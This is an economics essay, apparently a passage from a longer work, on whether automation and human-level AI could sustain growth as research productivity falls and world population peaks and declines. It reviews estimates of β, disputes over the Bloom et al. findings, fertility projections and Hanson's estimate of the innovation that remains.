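Tadepalli's estimate for capability assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The human share therefore falls towards zero as AI improves, and no task stays out of reach forever. The model can be used to test whether progress is fast enough if there is no ceiling below human level, but not whether such a ceiling exists. It also leaves out the computing power needed to train systems and run experiments,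 which might run short sooner than the computing power needed to run AI researchers.

### When researchers can be built

If AI can match people but not surpass them, investment can increase the number of researchers. Even with fixed technology, if machines can do every job, including building and running more machines, an extra machine does not stand idle for lack of a worker, so its returns do not diminish. Suppose each machine produces output worth 30 per cent of the cost of a new one every year, and its owner reinvests half of that. After subtracting 5 per cent for wear, the stock grows by 10 per cent a year. It doubles about every seven years without any invention or any system smarter than a person.

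The cost of machines still matters, because if each machine produced only 8 per cent of its cost, reinvesting half of that output would not cover the wear, and the stock of machines would shrink.

Some of the machines do research. If their number also grows by 10 per cent a year, they give research the growing workforce that a shrinking population cannot. With β = 3, technology then advances by 3.3 per cent a year, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Better technology makes every machine more productive, so owners have more to reinvest and the stock of machines grows faster than 10 per cent. The number of machine researchers then grows faster too, which speeds up technological progress further. Growth therefore accelerates even though each researcher is no cleverer than before.

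This loop is central to Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review of the case for explosive growth. They find such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

If σ is one, growth can accelerate without machines doing everything. Trammell and Korinek give the condition for a constant population, which comes from Aghion and colleagues. If β is 3 and the machines' share is the same in production as in research, growth accelerates once that share passes three quarters. Income in such models becomes infinite at a definite date. That is impossible in a real economy, so the sensible reading is that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

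### Automating research but not production

The result is much weaker if machines do all the research but people still have to do part of the production. Human labor then limits output, and so limits how fast the economy can build new machine researchers. In Trammell and Korinek's model, with β = 3 and no duplication of research, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from a third to half of the population growth rate. If the population is constant, technology still improves more and more slowly.

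Technology still reaches a plateau if the population shrinks. In the example where the workforce falls by 1 per cent a year, if the switch to machine researchers immediately multiplied research tenfold, technology would level off at about 4.6 times today's level, compared with 3.1 times when people keep some of the research tasks. Human-level AI that could work only in offices and laboratories might therefore not prevent a plateau, unless the extra research also led to machines that could do physical work.

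Trammell and Korinek think it probably would. They consider machines that can do all production tasks feasible in principle, and even a temporary burst of research would bring them closer. They also give reasons why the returns to research might be higher than β = 3 suggests. The average researcher has become less able as a larger share of the population has gone into research, whereas a company could run many copies of its best system. One estimate that corrects for this decline in ability reduces β from 3 to about 1.7. For computer chips β is far lower, and for software it appears to be below one. If machine researchers mainly needed better chips and software, those fields could keep accelerating even if the rest of the economy did not. But chip factories need equipment, power and construction from other industries, so the figures for a single field may exaggerate what it could achieve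 alone.

Automation also depends on wages. A machine that could do all human work but cost ten times as much as human labor would be unprofitable today, but Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages will eventually make it profitable. This holds in a slowdown, because wages keep rising without limit. It may not hold in a plateau, because wages could stop at three times today's level, leaving the machine too expensive. The timing of the stall therefore affects whether human-level AI ever becomes profitable, as well as whether anyone invents it.

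### Restrepo's economy without superintelligence

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest account of growth when machine ability stops at human level. Restrepo assumes that people have discovered how to do every kind of useful work with computers and that computing power grows forever, but he explicitly does not assume superintelligence. In his model, computers can control machinery when a job requires it, and jobs that are hard to imitate, such as therapy, take more computing power.

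He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from accessory work, such as live performance or fine dining. Only bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Computers eventually do all of it, though people may do some alongside them, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people alone would hold everything else back. Some accessory work may stay with people without stopping growth.

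Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, or at 1 + 1/β times that rate once science is included. With β = 3 and computing power growing by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 13.3 per cent. The human population can shrink without affecting the long-run growth rate. Wages stop rising once they reach the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

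Growth in Restrepo's model is steady rather than explosive, mainly because he takes the growth of computing power as given. In the loop described above, a richer economy can invest in more computers, so their growth speeds up. His result shows that even without that feedback, growth can continue while the population shrinks. But it assumes an ever-growing supply of computers, which an economy short of workers might struggle to build before AI reaches human level.

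*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the transition to full automation. As Trammell and Korinek explain, the paper shows that if automation runs ahead of investment, machines can become perfect substitutes for additional workers before they can do every task. There are then too few machines for all the tasks they can do, so people return to some of those tasks. If this continues, capital accumulation drives growth just as it does under full automation. When Korinek and Suh fit their model to economic data and let automation finish, wages rise at first, then fall and stagnate at a low level, even though growth can continue.

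### What could still limit a human-level economy

Machines need land, energy and materials. If a fixed resource is essential and hard to replace, it eventually stops growth, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Natural resources account for only a small share of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. But if energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would equal all the energy in that sunlight in about 90 years.

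A milder constraint would slow growth without ending it. If land receives 5 per cent of income and σ is one, machines alone can no longer keep the economy growing with fixed technology, because adding more of them brings weakly diminishing returns. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the economy then grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with 1.5 times when machines receive a third of income. Computing also has limits. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers today and a possible 10^54 in the long run. At 10 per cent growth a year, reaching that limit would take about 800 years. An economy with human-level AI might therefore stop growing eventually, but it would be far richer by then than it is today.

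Some experiments, such as a trial that follows patients for five years, cannot be sped up by adding researchers. Trammell and Korinek show that if such steps are essential, adding researchers may speed up technological progress only up to some maximum percentage rate, though the level of technology can still rise forever. Researchers may also run short of practical experience. Much of AI's recent progress came from the vast stock of text and images on the internet, and further progress may require information that only real economic activity produces.

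Incentives could also hold back research. A company that invents something earns profits until a rival invents something better, and faster machine researchers shorten that period. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) study companies that choose between safe improvements and risky combinations of distant ideas. Under some conditions, automating more of the research at first makes companies more ambitious, but past a certain point it pushes them towards small improvements, because rivals would soon overtake a major invention. Growth may still rise because inventions arrive more often, but in some of their simulations it falls. Public funding could offset this effect, since it comes from private companies' incentives rather than a limit on what machine researchers can do.

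### The argument over weak links

Most economists' doubts about rapid growth stem from weak links, the essential tasks that still need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's work, identifies these as the main reason the two camps disagree. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

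Jones and Tonetti estimate the delay with a model in which machines help produce both goods and ideas, new ideas lead to further automation, and σ is 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. If instead the whole economy automates at the pace of the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. This faster simulation starts from growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so it describes what would happen if AI had already transformed the economy.

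The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile, and Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

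Even if the slow simulation is right, it shows a delay, with growth still accelerating for decades. Whether growth then fades depends on who does the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases: machines eventually do everything, the human share falls towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3 per cent of the tasks forever. If people keep that 3 per cent, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people themselves improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. All three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so past data and current growth figures cannot show which one the world is on.

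Their simulations also assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year. In this model, new ideas make people better at their tasks, and output pays for the research that produces those ideas. If people kept some tasks forever and the population instead shrank by a steady percentage each year, output would eventually shrink too, new ideas would dwindle and the economy would approach a plateau. Weak links slow growth in every version of the model, but they lead to a plateau only if some are permanent and the population keeps falling.

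Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) answer the objection by looking at the speed of automation. In their model, as Bazzichi and colleagues describe it, advances in one field of research help the others, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's finding that the shrinking of the human share can matter as much as its existence. Neither model shows that automation will stay fast as the remaining tasks become harder.

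A common version of the objection is that people will always have some essential work, because new jobs keep appearing as old ones disappear. Trammell and Korinek accept that new jobs make full automation further away than a list of today's tasks suggests. But people perform new tasks with the same finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that have all those abilities can do the new tasks too. The weak-links argument is therefore strong for AI below human level and much weaker for AI that reaches it, since no mental task would then need a person. The remaining weak links would be physical work, scarce resources, slow experiments and services that customers want from a human being. If people spent most of their income on such services, measured economic growth could slow while research continued to accelerate.

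## Statistics on how much each researcher discovers

When research effort stops growing, how quickly progress slows depends on β, which measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology advances. Economists estimate β by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how much work people put into improving it. They get about 3 for the American economy as a whole and about 0.2 for computer chips. Critics dispute the measures of both progress and effort, because neither is easy to count.

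### How economists measure research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later 400 researchers raise them at the same rate, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research effort by dividing total research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If a company spends $20 million a year on research and a skilled worker earns $100,000, it has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 120 people and spends the rest on equipment. Unlike a headcount, this measure includes laboratories and equipment. It also uses pay to account for differences in ability, so an engineer who earns twice the usual wage counts as two. Dividing by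 the wage prevents a general pay rise from looking like an increase in effort.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew steadily, by about 35 per cent a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues therefore conclude that research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

To get β, we compare this fall with how far the technology advanced. The number of transistors rose about 1.16 million-fold, or about 20 doublings, based on figures in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. If each doubling took 15.5 per cent more researchers than the one before, 20 doublings would multiply the number of researchers by 18. A β of 0.2 gives almost exactly this increase per doubling, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Chip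 research therefore got harder quite slowly, and the 18-fold rise in researchers is large mainly because the technology advanced so far.

Crop yields also kept rising while research effort multiplied. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life gained as fewer people died of a disease. Research productivity fell for heart disease and several types of cancer, by factors of 1.2 to 25.

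The economy-wide estimate uses total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment do not explain. Research productivity on this measure fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Technology rose a little more than threefold over the same period. Cubing that increase gives roughly 41, so β is about 3.

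### What counts as one idea

Guzey and colleagues point out that if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, rather than a fixed percentage, the same chip figures imply that each researcher achieved about 64,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. The two results do not conflict. With β at 0.2, each researcher adds a smaller percentage every year but a much larger number of transistors, because the percentage applies to a far bigger total.

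Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, asks why equal percentage gains should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because living standards have grown by a fairly steady percentage for over a century. They concede in the paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Percentages are the right choice for a question about economic growth, but less obviously so for a question about one invention, where the answer depends on how many steps remain and how much work each takes.

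The choice of unit matters much less for the economy as a whole. The percentage each researcher added to the level of technology fell 41-fold, while that level rose a little more than threefold, so the absolute amount each researcher added still fell about twelvefold.

Guzey and colleagues have a stronger case against the medical results. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life instead of percentages because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line. If economists always choose the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured output barely changes, and productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Guzey and colleagues also calculated that medical research productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell by a factor of 1.9 if they counted percentage gains in life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if they assumed that each extra year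 of life takes a growing number of ideas.

Bloom and colleagues answer that linear progress strengthens their point, because if even a constant absolute gain each year takes ever more researchers, a constant percentage gain would take more still. This is a good defence of their claim about exponential growth, but it doesn't justify the broader impression that good ideas are running out in every field.

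### Whether productivity statistics miss innovation

Total factor productivity can fall while technology improves. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

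Free products also make output harder to measure. When readers moved from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Wikipedia, they gained an encyclopaedia more than 60 times as large, but measured output fell because Wikipedia is free.

These are serious reasons to distrust the figure for any one decade or country, but they would have to be far more serious to explain away the long decline. If statisticians measured growth correctly in the 1930s, research productivity could have stayed constant only if recent growth were 41 times the measured rate. Where measured growth is 1 per cent a year, true growth would have to be 41 per cent. Even if true growth were twice the measured rate, which would be an enormous error, research productivity would still have fallen about twentyfold. So β for the whole economy could well be lower than 3, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

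### Whether spending measures effort

The chip estimate depends on which companies and research Bloom and colleagues include. A post on the blog Nintil points out that Intel dominates some versions of the calculation, and raises the possibility that Intel was simply getting worse at research.

Guzey and colleagues try to reverse the result with four adjustments:

1. They count only the companies' semiconductor research, which reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Bloom and colleagues report this version too.
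2. They suppose that half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. The rise is now 4-fold.
3. They suppose that the most gifted people left for software, so that the average chip researcher had a quarter as many ideas. The rise disappears.
4. They suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made each researcher half as effective. Chip ideas have now become twice as easy to find.

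Guzey and colleagues offer this as a test of how fragile the estimate is, and say they find it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. Only the first adjustment comes from data on what the companies were researching. β for chips would still be above zero in both cases, at 0.15 instead of 0.2 with an 8-fold rise and 0.1 with a 4-fold rise.

Bloom and colleagues say their method already adjusts for differences in talent, because less able researchers earn less and therefore count for less. But this works only if pay reflects ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 22 per cent more than the average male graduate. If the best researchers are worth many times their salaries, a field can lose most of its talent while its measured research effort barely falls.

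In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of equally able researchers worked on chip density worldwide in 1975 and 2005. That is hard to believe, so the dispute is mostly about how large β is.

### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea

Research productivity combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate them using 45 years of patent records for every American firm. They find that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to, and that the link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its productivity has stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that their patents don't account for has declined.

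Patents measure ideas imperfectly, since firms can file more of them without discovering more. But an earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* looked at high-quality patents and found little evidence of a general decline in those either.

These results need not contradict semi-endogenous growth. Fort and colleagues relate growth in patents to growth in productivity. If the same relationship holds for the whole economy, steady growth requires the number of patents to keep rising by a steady percentage. Research effort must then keep rising too, unless patents per unit of research rise fast enough to sustain that increase alone. Economic growth could therefore slow if the number of researchers stayed constant, even if each researcher kept patenting at the same rate.

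Their paper does not cover the cause of the missing growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from an American economic policy organisation, suggests that ideas are spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that fewer companies are being founded as workforce growth slows, and that large firms are using political influence to block competitors. The magazine Asterisk also suggests that ideas may have become "harder to sell".

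If these explanations are right, the productivity statistics exaggerate how hard it will be to invent human-level AI. An AI laboratory can get the new methods it needs even if small manufacturers are slow to adopt last decade's software. Weak growth would still hurt research indirectly, because a poorer society has less to spend on it.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, similarly find that the return American manufacturers earned on an extra dollar of research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They conclude that research must also have gone out of date faster as rivals competed more intensely. This could explain why companies gained more from research while national growth stagnated, since part of what one company gains from an invention is business that another loses. High returns to companies are therefore weak evidence that the same research now adds more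 to technology as a whole.

### Whether new fields replace exhausted ones

Research on any one technology may get harder while research as a whole does not. Guzey and colleagues imagine an economist a century or two ago who studied mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and who might have found sharply diminishing returns but still missed the transistor. Bloom made much the same point in an interview, calling it obvious that individual areas slow down and asking whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

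The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a steeper curve follows each time and that technology as a whole grows exponentially (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

Figures for the whole economy are the better test because they include the new fields. Since the 1930s, people have created the semiconductor, software and biotechnology industries, yet measured research productivity fell 41-fold. Errors in the statistics may hide some of what these fields contributed. But for Kurzweil's pattern to sustain growth with a constant number of researchers, new fields would have to contribute far more than they have so far.

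Even Paul Romer, the economist most associated with the rival theory, has moved towards this view. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he said his 1990 model predicted far too much acceleration as the number of researchers grew. He thought Jones was right that something must offset the increase, and suggested that past discoveries might make new ones harder to find.

### Research productivity in AI

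For AI, the closest equivalent to transistor density is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.1-fold each time the total of all past research doubles. In the idea production function, technology grows in proportion to accumulated research raised to the power 1/β, so this estimate implies a β of about 0.93. That is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's judgement that β for software is below one, though Tadepalli's range also includes values above one.

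| Technology | β | Research effort needed for the same percentage growth after the technology doubles | Gain in technology when accumulated research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 32-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency in AI | 0.93 | 1.9 times as much | 2.1-fold |
| US economy as a whole | 3 | 8 times as much | 1.26-fold |

The rows differ partly because their units differ. Doubling the productivity of the whole economy doubles what people can produce with the same labour and equipment, but doubling the transistors on a chip does not double what a person can do with it. A low β for AI efficiency doesn't mean human-level AI is close, because efficiency gains alone don't enable a system to do new tasks.

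The estimate is uncertain because AI research depends on both researchers and computing for experiments, and laboratories have expanded both at once. Suppose that over some period the number of researchers rose 10-fold, computing for experiments rose 1,000-fold, and algorithmic efficiency also rose 1,000-fold. The same record would fit a β of about 0.33 if the increase in researchers produced all of the efficiency gain, or a β of 1 if the increase in computing did.

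But once the number of researchers stops growing, progress would continue at the same pace only if computing had been driving it, and only for as long as laboratories could keep buying more. If researchers had been driving it, more chips would not help. To distinguish the two cases, economists would need periods when one input grew much faster than usual while the other did not, or laboratories that combined the two in very different proportions.

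Measuring effort by spending makes the problem worse. This method divides a laboratory's computing budget by a skilled worker's wage and counts the result as effective researchers. If the budget and the wage stay constant while the price of computing halves, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments, but its measured research effort does not change. Any discoveries from the extra experiments then appear as higher productivity per researcher. If computing became more expensive, AI research would look less productive even if the supply of ideas had not changed.

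### From falling productivity to an invention out of reach

Despite these disputes, strong evidence shows that each equal percentage gain in a mature technology takes more effort than the last. This supports the prediction that progress will slow if research effort stops growing, but it does not show that progress will stop, since transistor counts kept doubling even as research productivity fell.

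Some of the fall in discoveries per researcher may reverse if the workforce shrinks, because fewer researchers would duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, halving the workforce cuts the rate of progress by only about 40 per cent.

Researchers also cannot use past research productivity to estimate how far away a particular invention is. An engineer in the 1930s with perfect records of work on vacuum tubes could have calculated how much more effort the next 10 per cent improvement would take, but could not have used those records to estimate when someone would invent the transistor, because it worked on a different principle.

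## Population projections and the research effort that remains

How much more research people will do depends on how many people there will be. Demographers can forecast population fairly well for the next thirty years, because most of the people who will become parents in that time are already alive. But a plateau depends on population in the centuries after that, which nobody can project without assuming a birth rate.

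### When the population peaks

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest official projection, projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

Women now have 2.25 children on average, and a population needs about 2.1 to hold steady in the long run. A population can keep growing for decades after the birth rate drops below this "replacement" level, because the large generations born when families were bigger are still having children. This momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the growth the UN expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. This part of the projection is the best grounded because it depends mainly on people who are already alive.

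In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect an earlier and lower peak of about 9 billion people around 2056. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which they put nearer 2.20 children per woman worldwide because more people die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection puts that crossing two decades away, as Aris (2026) points out in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

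For their main evidence, they compared the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries with nearly complete records, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), a Polish report on the paper. Those countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The gap was 36.5 per cent in Colombia and 24.1 per cent in Thailand.

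This is good evidence that the UN overestimates current births in those countries, but weaker evidence about places such as Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which have much poorer registers and will largely determine when the world's population peaks.

Other forecasts fall in between. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, projected a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064. The UN's low variant, in which women have half a child fewer than in its main projection, has a peak close to the one that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect.

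| Projection | Peak year | Peak population | Fertility after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, main projection | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | about 1.8 in 2100 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 2064 | 9.7 billion | about 1.7 in 2100 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 2056 | 9 billion | well below replacement, with little recovery |
| United Nations, low variant | about 2053 | 8.95 billion | about 1.3 in 2100 |

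In all four projections, fertility is below replacement at the end of the century. If it stayed there, the population would keep shrinking. The projections differ on when the decline starts and how steep it is.

### Whether birth rates recover

The UN assumes that very low birth rates will partly recover, but does not expect them to return to replacement level. In South Korea, for example, it projects that fertility will rise from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 1.30 by 2100. For the 24 countries that have fewer than 1.4 children per woman and are already past their peak population, it estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of returning to 2.1 within thirty years.

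South Korea's fertility rate has risen for two years running, but only to about 0.8. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound of this kind, as women who postponed having children have them, but not much more. Their conclusion, reproduced in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), is a guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

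Their statistical model covers fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. It separates a worldwide trend from trends particular to each country, and 219 of the country trends point downwards, with none levelling off. They find that housing costs, smartphones and other common explanations cannot account for a fall this widespread. They conjecture that modern life, with its long schooling and inflexible careers, makes a third child expensive and makes it easy to remain childless.

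Small changes in how many children women have can produce a large fall in births. In an example from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 100 women have 180 children. If 11 more women have no children, 13 more have only one, and nobody has four, the total drops to 130, although three quarters of the women behave as before. Births could recover just as easily if preferences shifted the other way, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick know of nothing in an economy that would cause that shift.

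Dean Spears and Michael Geruso reach a similar view in *After the Spike* (2025). They look at 26 countries where women's average number of children over a lifetime fell below 1.9, and find that none has returned to replacement level. But nobody has yet observed low fertility in a country for two hundred years, and a plateau would require it worldwide for even longer.

### Hanson's estimate

Hanson calculates how much innovation is left if the world economy grows until the population peaks and shrinks forever after. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, so total future output measures total future innovation.

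Suppose an economy stops doubling every D years and starts halving every H years. If its output at the peak is 1 a year, all its later output adds up to H/ln 2. An economy that had kept growing would produce D × (2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson takes the growing economy's doubling time, D, as 23.9 years, the world average since 1980, and the shrinking economy's halving time, H, as 60 years. Over its entire decline, the shrinking economy then produces about as much as 87 years of output at the peak rate. An economy that kept growing would have produced as much in 43 years. If the peak comes in 30 years, the world can therefore expect about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. That total falls to 58 years if H is 30 years and rises to 92 if H is 120.

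These years assume a growing world, in which each year brings more innovation than the last, so they represent more innovation than they may appear to. A reader of Overcoming Bias instead counted in years of innovation at today's rate and got 150. That is too high because it treats the decline as a series of sudden halvings. A smooth decline gives about 117 years.

The formula does the same calculation as the one for the ceiling on technology with a shrinking workforce, but gives the result in years of growth. If β = 3 and technology grows by 1 per cent a year, research effort has to double every 23 years to sustain that pace, which is almost exactly Hanson's D. With these values, both formulas give a rise in technology of a little over half after the peak for a workforce that halves every 60 years.

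The table shows the results of both formulas for several birth rates, assuming 30 years between generations and a replacement rate of 2.1. The last column gives the level of technology relative to a value of 1 at the start of the decline.

| Children per woman | Years for the population to halve | Years' worth of innovation left, if the peak is in 30 years | Ceiling on technology, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
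| 1.8 | 135 | 95 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 74 | 1.54 |
| 1.2 | 37 | 62 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | 28 | 57 | 1.30 |

(Hanson pairs a halving time of 120 years with 1.68 children per woman. With replacement at 2.1, it takes about 1.77.)

The top row is close to what the UN expects for 2100, and the other three cover most of the range that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect. At 1.8 children per woman, technology nearly doubles after the peak, while at 1.0 it grows by less than a third.

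The date of the population peak matters about as much. If the decline starts in 60 years, as the UN's projection implies, Hanson's central estimate rises from 73 years to 103. That is too high, because the economy would probably slow well before the peak as population growth faded. But it shows that his upper limit of a century depends on an early peak.

Hanson concludes that building human-level AI by this deadline will be "quite a challenge", and that policies to slow AI down make it harder. The formula estimates how much innovation is left, but he doesn't estimate how much human-level AI requires, so his doubt about AI is a separate judgement.

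### Whether innovation follows the size of the economy

Hanson defends his central assumption by pointing out that firms and governments have long tried to boost innovation in their own areas, with little success. He infers that no other influence is strong enough to upset the simple relation between innovation and the size of the economy.

But Hanson measures growth by the size of the economy and decline by the size of the population, and the two can change at different rates for a long time. If the population shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year while income per person grows by 1 per cent, the economy shrinks by only about 0.2 per cent a year. Hanson acknowledges this for the early part of the decline. If about half of the world economy's past growth came from rising income per person, and income keeps responding to innovation in the same way, his central estimate rises from 73 years to about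 86. Innovation still runs out, because income per person eventually grows too slowly to offset the fall in population.

Overcoming Bias predicts a later loss in the other direction. It argues that companies in a shrinking economy would avoid high fixed costs and patch up old systems instead of replacing them, so output would fall faster than population. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so it is hard to say which correction is larger.

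Japan is an early example of a country with a shrinking workforce. Between 1991 and 2023, its economy grew by 0.79 per cent a year, compared with 2.60 per cent in the United States, according to Chip.pl. The gap was much smaller per working-age adult, with growth of 1.33 per cent in Japan and 1.73 per cent in the United States. So a country can get steadily richer while its workforce shrinks. But Japan could use ideas from the rest of the world, where research effort was growing fast, and there would be no such outside source if the whole world's population were shrinking.

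A more optimistic 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues finds that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and more patents for labour-saving technology. They argue that a shortage of young workers pushes companies to invent replacements for them. Smith, in *Economists should be worried about birth rates*, objects that the growth result loses statistical significance when Acemoglu and his colleagues adjust for education, urbanisation and region. He also points out that fewer people means fewer customers for whatever the new machines produce. Even if the result holds, it has the same problem, because it compares countries that can all adopt one another's inventions.

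One of Hanson's readers offered the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost about half its people and the Renaissance followed. The case shows that a smaller population can innovate, but not what happens when a population keeps shrinking, because Europe's population eventually recovered.

### Where more researchers could come from

Hanson also assumes, in effect, that the fraction of the world's effort going into research will stay the same. That fraction could rise a great deal. Around 2020, according to UNESCO, India had roughly 260 researchers per million people and China had 1,600, compared with about 4,500 in the United States and nearly 9,000 in South Korea. If China and India reached the American rate, they would add about ten million researchers to a world total of around nine million.

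This would slightly more than double human research capacity if the new researchers were as productive as the existing ones. In the example where the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, doubling capacity raises the ceiling on technology from 1.59 times today's level to about 1.91. Doubling every researcher's productivity would have the same effect.

Women make up about a third of the world's researchers. If as many women as men did research, and no men left, the research workforce would grow by a third and the ceiling would rise to 1.71. The gap is wider among inventors. Jones cites patent data showing that women made up less than 3 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12 per cent in 2016.

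Societies also waste talent among children from poorer families. Bell, Chetty and colleagues found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) that children from the richest 1 per cent of American families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Ability or schooling may explain some of that difference, but the gap was large even among children with similar scores in early mathematics tests. Better selection could therefore produce more excellent researchers without a larger population.

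These gains matter more because of where people will live. The UN expects countries whose populations have already peaked, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia, to lose 14 per cent of their people over thirty years, and those still growing in 2054 to gain 38 per cent. Many of the countries that now do most of the world's research are in the shrinking group or close to it, so the research workforce could peak decades before the world's population does, or decades after if young people in Nigeria and Pakistan get the chance to do research. Kenny (2023) makes widening this opportunity his main recommendation in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, arguing that prolonging rapid progress requires "radically reduced discrimination in the global opportunity to innovate".

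These sources can grow for a long time, but not forever. The world has roughly 1,300 researchers per million people. A gradual rise to South Korea's level could offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year for nearly two centuries. In the same example, technology would double after about 250 years, whereas without that rise it would never double. It would eventually level off at about 2.1 times today's level.

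That calculation assumes that every new researcher is as good as existing ones, which is optimistic for a sevenfold expansion. Kenny gives other reasons to expect less. Researchers need more and more years of study to reach the edge of what is known, and they increasingly have to work in large teams, which takes time. In rich countries, education is also growing much more slowly than it used to.

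Ageing also hinders research. The UN expects people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. Kenny links the ageing of researchers to the fall in discoveries per researcher, and Hanson thinks young people innovate more. But if birth and death rates settle down, the mix of old and young people eventually stops changing, even in a shrinking population. Ageing therefore lowers the ceiling once, much as the entry of women raises it once. If ageing cut research capacity by a fifth, the ceiling in the example would fall from 1.59 to about 1.50.

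### How long a decline could last

A permanent halt to the population decline would remove the ceiling on technology, which no one-time gain in researchers can do. Suppose the population falls by 1 per cent a year for a century and then stabilises at 37 per cent of today's level. Technology passes the old ceiling of 1.59 after about 200 years and doubles after about 560. If the population instead stabilises at a tenth of today's level, doubling takes about 1,660 years. This is extremely slow, but the research eventually gets done if people retain what they already know.

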